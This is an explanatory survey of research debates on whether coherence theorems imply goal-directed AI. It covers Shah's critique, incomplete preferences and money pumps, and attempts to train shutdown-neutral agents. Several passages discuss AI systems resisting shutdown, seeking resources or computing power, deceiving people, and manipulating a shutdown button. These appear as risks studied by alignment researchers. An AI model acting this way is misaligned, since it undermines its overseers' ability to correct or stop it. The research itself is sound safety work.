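Shah also asks readers to imagine a universe without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything perfectly. If the argument that advanced AI is dangerous works in our universe, it should work there too. But in that universe the axioms require only that choices be transitive, and it would be very surprising if transitivity alone implied a danger to humanity. He thinks the danger depends on how a system ranks particular outcomes, which the theorem has almost nothing to do with.

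Philosophers had seen the problem before. Shah later found essentially all of his technical points in *Rational preference*, a work on decision theory that uses the term "fine individuation" for distinguishing outcomes by details such as when they happen. Suppose someone picks an apple over a banana on Monday, a banana over a cherry on Tuesday, and a cherry over an apple on Wednesday. These choices form a cycle if the outcomes are just fruits, but not if the day is part of the outcome, because Monday's banana and Tuesday's banana are then different outcomes. Distinguishing outcomes this finely makes the axioms trivial, because no behaviour could violate them.

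The philosopher's solution is to ask people whether they really distinguished outcomes so finely, and to call them inconsistent if they didn't. Shah reads this as more or less admitting that behaviour alone can't reveal an inconsistency. The solution would work for AI systems only if they could accurately report their own preferences.

The same philosopher thinks "maximise expected utility" is misleading advice, because you are already doing so if you obey the axioms, and you have no utility function to maximise if you break them. The philosopher thinks the useful advice is to attend to the axioms.

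### The twitching robot and its companions

Shah gives three examples of systems that maximise a utility function without being goal-directed:

- A robot that constantly twitches. In the discussion he settled on a version with a random number generator connected to its motors.
- An agent that always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A".
- An agent with a random fixed policy. Someone picks an action at random for every possible history, and the agent follows the resulting table.

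Shah argues that nobody can exploit these systems. Suppose a stranger offers the second agent a penny for its house. If "accept" is the only available action that starts with "A", the agent takes the penny, and it will take every later offer too. The agent never preferred keeping the house, though an observer might call this exploitation. The twitching robot and the agent with the table don't seem to have preferences at all, so Shah thinks it makes little sense to talk of exploiting them.

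A commenter objected that the robot might still be dangerous, since it can't twitch if it breaks and so might seek resources to protect itself. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent would be a threat if it tried to twitch as much as possible, but this robot isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down, the construction yields a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at that exact moment.

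None of the three seems intelligent either, though any of them could be intelligent in Shah's weaker sense if it contained an accurate model of the world that it never used. All three would score badly on Legg and Hutter's scale, because they would collect little reward in most environments.

It is also hard to find a definition of "preference" that would make the theorem apply to every AI system without applying to everything else. One option is to ask which of two histories the system would choose if it had plenty of time to think. But we could ask the same about a thermostat or a rock. If we say a rock can't choose, we need an account of choosing that includes AI systems but excludes thermostats. The other option is to infer preferences from behaviour, but then every system counts as a maximiser again.

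The examples also cast doubt on the common warning that a superintelligent system with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the mistake leads only to a minor injury. The warning is plausible when the mistake concerns a high-level concept, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Utility functions that depend on such concepts are a small and unusual group, and Shah thinks all of them lead to goal-directed behaviour. He would therefore restate the warning to be about slightly wrong *goals*.

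### World states or histories

The most common objection is that nobody meant utility functions over histories. One commenter pointed out that the examples in Yudkowsky's essay are all about world states. If utility can depend on the time, even an agent that pays to go round in circles is coherent, because it might most want B at times 1, 4 and 7, C at times 2, 5 and 8, and A at times 3, 6 and 9. The commenter thought that people should expect an AI system to have a utility function over world states, and that Shah was attacking a claim Yudkowsky never intended.

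Shah agreed about the circular agent and about Yudkowsky's intention, but argued that the intended argument depends on an intuition about what AI systems will care about, which doesn't follow from the mathematics. The theorem works with either kind of outcome, so choosing world states is an extra assumption that needs a reason. He thought there were reasons, such as people wanting goal-directed agents. But anyone who accepts one of those reasons already expects goal-directed behaviour and doesn't need the theorem.

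He also doubted that world states would rescue the argument, unless they were very coarse and recorded only the features that people care about. The fruit trades show why. An agent that starts with a dollar finishes one cycle with an apple and 97 cents. That is a different world state from an apple and a dollar, so a utility function over world states can rank it higher, and likewise for every step on the way. The trades count as a mistake only if we assume that the agent would rather have the extra three cents. (Free swaps that bring the agent back to exactly the same state are another matter, because a state can't be better than itself.)

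Records of the past cause a similar problem. If the player in the Two Coins Game writes down every guess, the final world state includes that record, so a utility function over world states can reward alternating guesses. Another commenter proposed ruling this out by considering only environments whose states contain no log of the agent's actions. Shah's construction doesn't obviously work there, but a person again has to add the restriction.

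The commenter who raised the circular agent also suggested a compromise, in which utility may depend on how long the agent spends in each state, but only proportionally. An agent that prefers an hour in A to an hour in B must then also prefer ten hours in A to ten hours in B. This excludes the function that gives 1 for following the policy and 0 otherwise, while still letting the past matter a little. The compromise may be closer to what most people have in mind than utility over histories, which is too permissive because it allows any behaviour, or utility over world states alone, which is too restrictive for many purposes. For example, if every trace of a theft has gone, a utility function over world states can't distinguish stolen money from earned money.

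### Counterfactual behaviour and particular systems

Another critic called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility. In his view, applying a coherence theorem to a system requires some notion of resources, efficiency and outcomes, and the result is trivial only if that notion is trivial. He added that the argument from histories works less well when researchers specify everything a system would do in other circumstances, as they often can in practice.

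Shah accepted that expected utility maximisation has content once we know a system's counterfactual behaviour. He may have conceded too much, because a policy already covers every possible history, including those that never happen, and for any policy we can construct a utility function that it maximises. Counterfactual choices can reveal an inconsistency only if we decide which outcomes count as the same in different circumstances, for example by treating every apple as equally good.

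His other reply seems stronger. Someone who knows only that a future system is "intelligent" has no information about its counterfactual behaviour, so the general argument can't rely on that behaviour. The situation is different for a particular system, such as the critic's example of *E. coli*, a bacterium that has to use limited resources efficiently while it swims in search of food. The critic expected coherence theorems to make real predictions about it, and thought that even failed predictions would teach us something about the bacterium or the selection pressures on it. Shah agreed, because it is often easy to see what counts as a limited resource for a particular organism or machine.

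Shah and the critic mostly agreed by the end, but the critic still thought that Shah's essay had left many readers thinking coherence arguments are much harder to apply to real systems than they are.

### When the description is useful

In 2019 Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's argument but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he asks whether it is a good idea to model a system as an expected utility maximiser, rather than whether we can. We can model anything this way, even a bottle cap, but doing so is a good idea for far fewer things.

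Describing a system as a utility maximiser can be useful for two reasons. First, it may save effort. You could predict a chess program's moves by working through its source code on paper, but it is usually much easier to ask what you would do if you wanted to win. Second, the description may be shorter than the alternatives, though for the twitching robot it is far longer. A few lines of code that print "twitch" over and over are enough to predict the robot. Predicting it as a utility maximiser would take a model of the whole world, a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot's twitches actually cause, and a search for the best action, and the predictions would be no better. Fernandez compares explaining the robot with that utility function to saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

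He proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as an expected utility maximiser. The choice of programming language affects the comparison, but only by a fixed amount. He expects most systems that meet this test to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals. If you know a system's goals better than its habits, the best prediction is often that it will do what you would do in its place, which would usually include staying switched on and getting more computing power.

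Shah replied that the definition "proves too much" if people use it to argue that AI is dangerous. Many of his relatives have no better way to predict a laptop than to treat it as pursuing a goal, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the first version, which depends on who is predicting. It is weaker against the second, because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on what his relatives know. Another reply, in defence of the definition, was that it should also cover mice, which behave like agents without being dangerous. On this view, danger increases with the *optimisation power* of the best model of the system, meaning how effectively the modelled agent achieves its ends.

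One commenter liked the definition but pointed out a practical drawback. To learn whether an AI design is best modelled as an expected utility maximiser, someone has to work out how it would behave and compare that with how various maximisers would behave. Anyone who can do that can probably work out directly whether the system would deceive people, which is what they wanted to know.

Shah saw no real conflict between Fernandez's post and his own. He had wanted people to base arguments about danger on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation, and Fernandez had done so.

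### Starting from goals

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that Shah's core argument was correct. But she took Yudkowsky to be making only a conditional claim about agents that already have goals, and on that reading the theorems were never meant to prove the third step of the chain.

Kosoy didn't think the conditional claim is much use either, because the term "expected utility maximiser" excludes so little without further constraints. Her preferred model of reasoning in complex environments, quasi-Bayesian reinforcement learning, doesn't look like expected utility maximisation. It can be interpreted that way, but the interpretation leaves part of the behaviour unspecified. She concluded that the assumptions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are a poor basis for studying goal-directed behaviour, and that researchers should look for better ones.

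She disagreed more strongly with what she took to be Shah's practical conclusion, that people should build AI without goals. She argued that a defence against dangerous AI would need sophisticated long-term plans for the physical world, and that the ability to make such plans is goal-directed almost by definition. Shah said that he no longer held the view she was criticising, if he ever had, but he rejected the link between planning and goals. He gave the example of Google Maps, which finds good plans and leaves people to carry them out, without pursuing resources or its own survival.

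Kosoy answered that Google Maps works entirely within a model that people gave it. A generally intelligent system would have to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently sophisticated model implies that resources and survival are useful. Kosoy also argued that having people carry out the plans would make little difference. If they follow a plan they can't understand, they are just an extension of the AI system, and if they can understand it, they could equally well let the system carry it out.

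Knowing that resources are useful is different from trying to get them, so Kosoy's reply doesn't show that such a planner would have goals of its own. But Kosoy does identify a danger that Shah's distinction doesn't remove. A planner with no goals could recommend seizing resources if that helped with the task someone had set it, and the person following the plan might not notice.

The 2026 dispute over the title of Shah's essay was partly about the same issue. One critic thought the title was false and had misled many people, though he granted that the essay made a valid point. He noted that Shah treats reward maximisation separately, and argued that developers are roughly training current AI systems to maximise reward. He would have accepted the title "Coherence arguments do not *universally* entail goal-directed behavior", but thought that claim was obvious.

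The commenter who had divided the argument into two claims defended the title. He thought Shah's point was that the argument needs both claims, including the one that outcomes matter to the agent. Without that claim, the agent could desire to reject all planning and act at random from moment to moment, and it could satisfy that desire with perfect competence and never seek any resources.

He also warned against defining coherence in a way that builds in goal-directedness. If "coherent" means "effective at bringing about future outcomes", then coherence implies goal-directedness, but the argument is partly circular. In the usual sense, an agent that satisfies its own preferences perfectly is coherent, even if those preferences have nothing to do with outcomes.

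### Expected utility maximisation plus X

In the comments under *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, one reader noticed that the arguments for danger had a common form: "expected utility/reward maximization + X implies catastrophe". X is an added premise that excludes systems like the twitching robot. The discussion contains four candidates:

- The agent can turn extra resources into utility.
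- The agent's reward function is typical of some broad class.
- The function is simple (although "1 for every action that starts with A" is simple too).
- Nobody specifically optimised the agent away from goal-directedness.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, reviewed the essay in 2019 and argued that it was important because it limits which arguments for worrying about goal-directedness are valid. He asked five questions that a valid argument might have to answer, and he and Shah both gave brief guesses at the answers.

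| Question | Filan's guess | Shah's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What arguments would imply goal-directed behaviour? | He doesn't know. | Arguments about what people will choose to build. He doesn't know of any others. |
| How likely is a random utility maximiser to be goal-directed? | Unlikely. | It depends on how the function is drawn, but in one natural case the chance is astronomically low. |
| How often should we think of a system as maximising utility in resources, perhaps with a slowly changing utility function? | Often, if the system is "intelligent". | This is probably a good model for some, perhaps many, of the powerful systems people will build. |
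| How goal-directed will people make their systems? | Relatively. The systems will probably resist most changes to their goals unless someone works to prevent it. | He doesn't know. It depends heavily on how people train them. |
| Does a system that is slightly goal-directed tend to become more so, and then behave badly? | Probably. | Not likely at low levels of intelligence, plausible at higher ones. |

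Shah's "astronomically low" estimate applies to a utility function that assigns an independent random number to every possible sequence of states and low-level actions, such as individual muscle movements. Every sequence is then equally likely to be the best, and almost all sequences of muscle movements are twitching. The estimate could be very different if the function assigned random numbers to world states instead.

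The last question is close to Grace's argument that weak goals grow stronger. One commenter suggested that a goal-directed part of an AI system will tend to remove behaviour that isn't goal-directed, and hoped for theorems about how little goal-directedness is enough to start the process. Shah thought this seemed right, but said that proving the goal-directed part prevails would require some assumption about the rest of the system.

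## The case that capable agents need not maximise expected utility

Shah granted that a superintelligent system would probably look like an expected utility maximiser, but denied that this gives it goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the first step of the chain. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), posted under the name EJT, he argues that an agent can violate the axioms of expected utility theory without ever losing anything by its own standards. If he is right, a capable system can avoid exploitation without being coherent, and that step loses its main support.

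### What a coherence theorem would have to show

Thornley thinks the argument from exploitation rests on a supposed mathematical result that an agent is liable to pursue a *dominated* strategy unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. He examined the theorems that writers on AI safety usually cite and found that none of them establishes that result.

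Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve trades or losses, so any explanation of why an agent would satisfy its axioms has to come from a separate argument.

One Dutch book theorem shows that someone can get an agent to accept a set of bets that guarantees a net loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability. This constrains only beliefs, so an agent that follows those rules can still have preferences that no utility function fits.

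The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that agents must maximise expected utility. It shows that a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possibility a nonzero probability. However, its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to agents whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive.

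That leaves money-pump arguments. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives one for each axiom in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Each is meant to show that an otherwise rational agent who breaks the axiom could be money-pumped, even if the agent knew in advance what choices it would face. Thornley points out that these arguments are not theorems, because they need assumptions about how the agent chooses. He also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, the others rest on an unsupported premise, so Thornley concentrates on the argument for completeness.

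### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Completeness can seem obvious. An agent that must choose between two options will choose one, and if it prefers neither, it seems to be indifferent between them.

Thornley replies that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. The test is whether a small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer that option. An agent that doesn't mind which of two pots of ten dollars it gets is indifferent, because it will prefer either pot if someone adds a dollar to it. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not give it one. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*.

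No utility function can represent a gap like this. If "no preference" meant equal utility, the egg and the egg with a dollar would both have the same utility as the album, and therefore as each other, but the agent prefers the egg with the dollar.

One way to get such preferences is to give an agent two utility functions and let it prefer one thing to another only when both functions agree. Suppose the first function gives the egg 10 and the album 5, the second gives the egg 5 and the album 10, and both add a little for each dollar. Both rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone, but they rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that.

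### The money pump and the rule that blocks it

Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus one cent, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with A.

1. A trader offers B in exchange for A. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers A− in exchange for B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.

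If it accepts both offers, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. This money pump, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, is weaker than the fruit cycle because the agent could refuse either trade without acting against any of its preferences.

Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. By the second offer, the agent has turned down A. Since A− is worse than A, the rule forbids the trade, and the agent keeps B. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A− to B.

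Thornley argues that the rule can never force the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The rule would cause a problem only by ruling out B, because B is worse than A, and leaving the agent with C, which is worse than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

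An agent that doesn't know what trades are coming can still regret its choices, but Thornley would blame its ignorance rather than its preferences. The proof also doesn't cover the agent that circled through the fruit, because its strict preferences aren't transitive. Once that agent has swapped its apple for a cherry, the rule forbids it to take the banana, because it likes the banana less than the apple it gave up. This stops the cycle, but only by making the agent refuse a banana that it prefers to its cherry.

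Gustafsson has a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences are supposed to force the loss. He argues that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. On that view, accepting A− in place of B can't be irrational, because the lost chance of A no longer matters. Since the whole sequence is irrational, he reasons, the mistake must have been giving up A. He concludes that the agent is rationally required to keep A in such cases, and builds the new pump on that requirement.

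Thornley answers that Gustafsson is trying to establish what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction that advanced systems will ignore options they can no longer reach. A system that follows Thornley's rule doesn't ignore them. Such a system would be easy to build as long as it has a memory, and it would have a good reason to use that memory here.

### Petersen's results

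Thornley's proof covers a simple kind of decision. Sami Petersen proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent *invulnerable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and, when they leave the choice open, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The second condition is more demanding, because it rules out even a chance of falling for the egg-and-album pump.

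Petersen's agents compare whole plans instead of single trades. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable at the time, then chooses any of them that was not beaten by another at an earlier point. At the start of the pump, "keep A" and "swap for B and stop" are both acceptable, but "swap twice" is not, because keeping A beats it.

Petersen shows that the rule makes agents invulnerable whether or not they know what will follow from their choices. The result holds for agents that make a new plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For agents that reason backwards from the end of the decision, it holds without that restriction. Petersen doesn't assume transitivity either, only that preferences are stable and contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

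Gambles raise a further difficulty for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box gives the agent the same chances of slightly better things, which seems a good reason to take it. But however the coin landed, one box holds the egg and the other holds the album, and the agent has no preference between them even with the dollar added. So it can be sure that it doesn't prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right.

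Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the first line of thought is correct and the agent ought to prefer the left box. If so, an agent with incomplete preferences should still take a free dollar, but its incomplete preferences mean that it needs a principle for gambles as well as a rule about options it has turned down.

### Was the definition too narrow?

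Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Thornley's title is false. Habryka uses "coherence theorem" to mean any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is an obvious example. He compared Thornley to someone who claims that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold.

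Thornley replied that he had taken his definition from earlier writers, and that the broader one doesn't help. The argument from exploitation still needs the premise that agents who can't be represented as expected utility maximisers are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and none of the theorems establishes this. Habryka's objection is therefore correct as a criticism of the title, but it doesn't refute the argument.

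Habryka also thought Thornley was attacking a position nobody holds, because one can easily imagine a very powerful AI system that satisfies the axioms except on one trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was disputing a weaker claim, that every agent outside expected utility theory would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. An agent that follows his rule is a counterexample even to this claim.

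In his last challenge, which was harder to dismiss, Habryka asked for a realistic case that "doesn't seem very dumb" in which a highly intelligent and economically useful system has incomplete preferences. Thornley later tried to provide one in his work on shutting down AI systems.

### Would agents gain by completing their preferences?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, once defended incomplete preferences, but another researcher, Nate Soares, changed Wentworth's mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell claim that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, by its own original preferences, if it commits in advance to completing them.

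Their example is a pair of people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a different one only if both prefer it.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

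Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They refuse both offers, so John averages 1.5 and David averages 2. If they agree beforehand not to use their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. John now averages 2 and David 2.5. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom.

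The deal needs adjusting when the offers are unbalanced. If the two start with anchovy three times out of four, giving up both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. The solution is for David to randomise, giving up his veto with a probability of one third. They then still have anchovy three quarters of the time, but pepperoni again replaces mushroom, so both averages rise by 0.25.

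Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third, as with A, A− and B. An agent without any such trio already behaves like a utility maximiser, since it can treat its remaining gaps as indifference. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent always has a reason to commit to more complete ones.

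Thornley had already noticed a weakness in the veto rule. Suppose an agent holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, which is A plus one cent. An agent that trades only for things it prefers will refuse B and stay with A, although it could have had A+. The veto rule causes this loss, since Petersen's agent, with the same preferences, would look ahead and finish with either B or A+.

Thornley puts this as a dilemma when discussing the pizza argument. If an agent knows that something better is available, it won't choose the worse option. If it doesn't know, the missed opportunity can't lead it to change its preferences. The argument works best when something that looks ahead, such as a designer or a training process, sets the preferences of an agent that doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their setting has this odd combination but think it is realistic in many cases. Thornley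 replies that people who look ahead could also choose to create agents with gaps in their preferences.

The pizza argument therefore addresses a different claim from the one Thornley started with. It gives a reason to expect that training or self-modification will remove gaps in some agents' preferences, much as Grace expects incoherent agents to face pressure to change, but it doesn't show that every agent with incomplete preferences is open to loss. Even then, the argument works only if the two sides share beliefs about what offers are coming and reach a bargain.

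### Do the gaps survive repeated choices?

Wentworth also worried that agents using Petersen's method might avoid losses only because they come to act as if their preferences were complete. In the pump, for example, an agent that has given up A for B will always keep B when offered A−, as if it preferred B to A−.

Petersen calls this *trammelling* and argues that it is limited. If the agent knows what choices lie ahead, it picks a plan at the start, and several plans are acceptable. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show it ever preferred hay.

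The agent may also face choices it never imagined. Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs if these choices only rearrange options the agent already knew about. If they introduce new options, a limited amount can occur. Suppose the agent's options fall into groups, such as eggs with various sums of money and albums with various sums of money, and it can compare options within a group but not between groups. The agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups. Roughly, these are the best option in each group.

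Wentworth replied that this moves the problem to the start, when the agent chooses a plan. He argued that if the agent picks a plan that ends with its shutdown button pressed, or one that ends with it unpressed, and then acts to carry out that plan, it doesn't help that both were acceptable at first. He wants an agent that never spends resources to influence the button, and he thinks the question is whether a gap shows up in its behaviour. Petersen agreed that his own rule doesn't guarantee this by itself. He said that Thornley's other conditions were meant to prevent manipulation of the button, and that he had not yet analysed an agent that satisfied all of them together.

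Another critic argued that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, there is a similarly powerful agent with complete preferences, which will often be simpler and more natural. Competition from such agents could make agents with incomplete preferences rare, but it wouldn't make them impossible or easy to exploit.

### A theorem about final states

In *a simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell give a theorem that doesn't begin with axioms about preferences. They consider a world without chance, where an agent's choices at each step depend only on the time and the current state, and only the final state has value.

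Suppose the states are "has an apple", "has a banana" and "has a cherry", the agent can switch between them at every step, and its policy is always to keep what it has. If this policy is optimal, the apple must be at least as valuable as the banana, because an agent with an apple could finish with a banana but doesn't. The banana must also be at least as valuable as the apple, because an agent with a banana doesn't switch either. The same reasoning applies to the cherry, so the policy is optimal only if all three are equally valuable, in which case every policy is optimal.

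The theorem generalises this. Suppose a policy sometimes steers towards one final state and sometimes towards another, although both are available each time. If the policy is optimal, those two states must have equal value. If such equalities link all the final states, the policy maximises only a function that gives every final state the same value. Any other policy maximises some function that distinguishes between final states.

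Wentworth and Lorell have a good reply to the claim that every policy maximises some utility function. They agree that this is true if rewards can appear at every step. But requiring value to depend only on the final state rules out some policies, and the proof doesn't require a trader or money pump. They think coherence is a meaningful constraint when a system acts now to influence things much later.

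The theorem is a weaker reply to Thornley. Its setting has no uncertainty, so it can't show that an agent weighs outcomes by their probability, which is the main content of *expected* utility. Wentworth and Lorell call this the most important sense in which the theorem is a toy. They also infer preferences from choices, so an agent that keeps its fruit because of a gap in its preferences counts as inconsistent, even if it has lost nothing it cares about. And Thornley's rule depends on what the agent has turned down, but a policy in this setting can't use that information unless the state records it.

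### Whether capable systems avoid exploitation

Even if Thornley were wrong and every departure from the axioms left an agent open to some loss, the argument would still depend on capable systems avoiding such losses. A philosopher who examined the argument premise by premise doubts that they always would.

One of his examples is a company board on which Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X to Y. The board's majority votes then form a cycle, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many still decide by majority vote, presumably because such cycles do little harm or because voting has other benefits.

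Coherence also gives only narrow protection against exploitation. Even if an AI system obeys the axioms perfectly, someone can still take advantage of it by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more than it does about the stock market. And coherence can be hard to achieve, because computing the best action over a detailed model of the world can be intractable. The effort might do more good if it went into learning about finance.

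A system that redesigns itself has another reason to hesitate before making itself coherent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a coherent successor must lack one of those preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C and would pay to swap C for A. The present system prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor would be paying for something worse.

He also found that nobody has an argument from sure loss for the continuity axiom. An agent that breaks it might pay a cent to avoid a one per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a cent to avoid a risk a million times smaller. The agent gets a real reduction in risk each time, although its choices look strange.

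He concludes that development will probably push advanced systems towards expected utility maximisation, particularly where exploitation is a serious danger, but not all the way. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that training removes strategies that run in circles, since such failures are likely to come up in training, while a gap between an egg and an album may never disadvantage a system.

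### Training agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to make AI systems accept shutdown. An agent with complete preferences might be exactly indifferent between running for a short time and a long time. But a slight improvement to the longer option would then give it a reason to resist shutdown, and a slight improvement to the shorter one would give it a reason to seek shutdown. If the agent instead has a gap between the two options, small improvements to either don't create a preference.

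Under the condition he proposes, an agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It can care a great deal about how well it does in a ten-step history and in a twenty-step one without preferring either length.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an attempt by Cullen and colleagues to train agents like this. They used deep reinforcement learning in gridworlds, which are simple games on a grid of squares. An agent could change how long the game lasted by moving onto a button. Their reward falls when the agent keeps producing games of the same length. They measured *usefulness*, which is how well the agent performs given the length of the game, and *neutrality*, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to produce each available length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

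Neutrality is good evidence of a gap in the agent's preferences when the available lengths offer different rewards, because an indifferent agent would switch to the length with the higher reward. The result also complicates the argument from selection, because training on a numerical reward produced the pattern that coherence arguments are supposed to rule out. It did so because the researchers chose a reward that favours that pattern. But a gridworld has few options and short histories, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern would persist in a system that makes long plans and can modify itself.

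*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why complete preferences make it difficult for an agent to be both useful and willing to shut down. If the agent's utility is the sum of a value for its action and a value for everything else, it can meet the paper's requirements for both only if the value of the action depends on context. An agent that learns its preferences from data without that context may satisfy one requirement and fail the other.

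### Intelligence and goals without a single utility function

Whether Thornley's agent is an exception to expected utility theory depends on what counts as an outcome. If utility functions can range over whole histories, the agent is not an exception, because Shah's construction works for any policy, including one that depends on what the agent has turned down. If an outcome is a long series of games, the gridworld agents likewise maximise expected reward, as they were trained to do. But if the outcomes are the egg, the album and the cent, no utility function can represent the agent's preferences. Any function that ranks A above A− must also rank B above A−, or below A, or both, and the agent has neither of those preferences.

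On that second reading, an agent can be intelligent and goal-directed without being representable as an expected utility maximiser. Petersen's agents predict the future, plan many steps ahead and never miss a sure gain. Only a perfect score on Legg and Hutter's scale requires an agent to maximise expected reward in every environment, and an agent with a lower score can still be extremely capable. It can also be goal-directed in Shah's sense. If someone locks the egg and the album in a safe, an observer can predict that the agent will look for the key, though not which of the two it will take.

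Such an agent could still be dangerous. Suppose it has two utility functions that rank eggs and albums differently but both rank more money above less. It then prefers more money and has the same reason to gather resources as an agent with a single such utility function. A gap removes the agent's motive to choose one option over another only when the gap is between those two options, which is why Thornley puts it between histories of different lengths.

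## Definitions and measures of goal-directedness

An agent that looks for the key to a safe is goal-directed in Shah's sense, but that sense relies on intuition. A useful definition has to classify some behaviour as not goal-directed, and researchers disagree about whether anyone has found such a definition.

### Utilities or concepts

Richard Ngo objected that Grace had no account of what makes a real agent a coherent maximiser. He thinks people introduced expected utility maximisation to make the intuitive idea of goal-directedness precise, and that it fails to do so. He says he doesn't know what Grace's claim means, and doubts that anyone else does. In his view, theorems about utility in simplified settings have made the concept look much better defined for real agents than it is.

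Ngo proposes instead to describe goals in terms of the concepts, instincts and desires that make up a mind, and the role each plays in the system's thinking. For example, to find out whether a cleaning robot wants a clean floor, someone might look for a concept of cleanliness inside it and check whether that concept affects its plans. He suspects that people who work on AI risk neglect such questions partly because they think they can talk about utilities instead.

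One commenter thought utility functions could supply the missing definition if people stopped treating them all as equally meaningful. A function that encodes only one exact trajectory doesn't look like a goal. The commenter expected that researchers could exclude such functions, for instance by treating some states or actions as equivalent, and that maximising one of the remaining functions would capture most of what matters about goal-directedness.

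Ngo answered that researchers in symbolic AI, the early approach that tried to program reasoning with explicit symbols and rules, had also tried to map internal concepts onto mathematics and had failed badly, though he admitted the analogy was loose. The commenter thought the task might be easier if the aim is to understand behaviour rather than to build a more capable machine.

### Agents and devices

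The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting a system. The *physical stance* works from its mechanism, while the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this distinction into a calculation. A falling stone is easy to classify, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

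The calculation has three steps:

1. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each action directly from the history so far. Take a large set of such rules, weight them, and find the average probability they give to the actions the system took. Call this D.
2. An *agent* is a utility function with an error rate. It usually takes an action that is best for its utility function, and sometimes makes a mistake. Average over utility functions and error rates in the same way, and call the result G.
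3. Start from even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where an object can move up, down, left or right. They allowed only four utility functions, one for reaching each balloon. Their devices react only to the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move, so each device distinguishes 24 possible situations.

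If a device makes the same move all n times it meets a situation, that situation contributes a factor of 6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)) to D. For a given balloon, if each cell has exactly one best move, the agent hypothesis gives a path of n moves with k mistakes the probability

(1/3)^k / ((n + 1) × C(n, k))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k moves are the mistakes.

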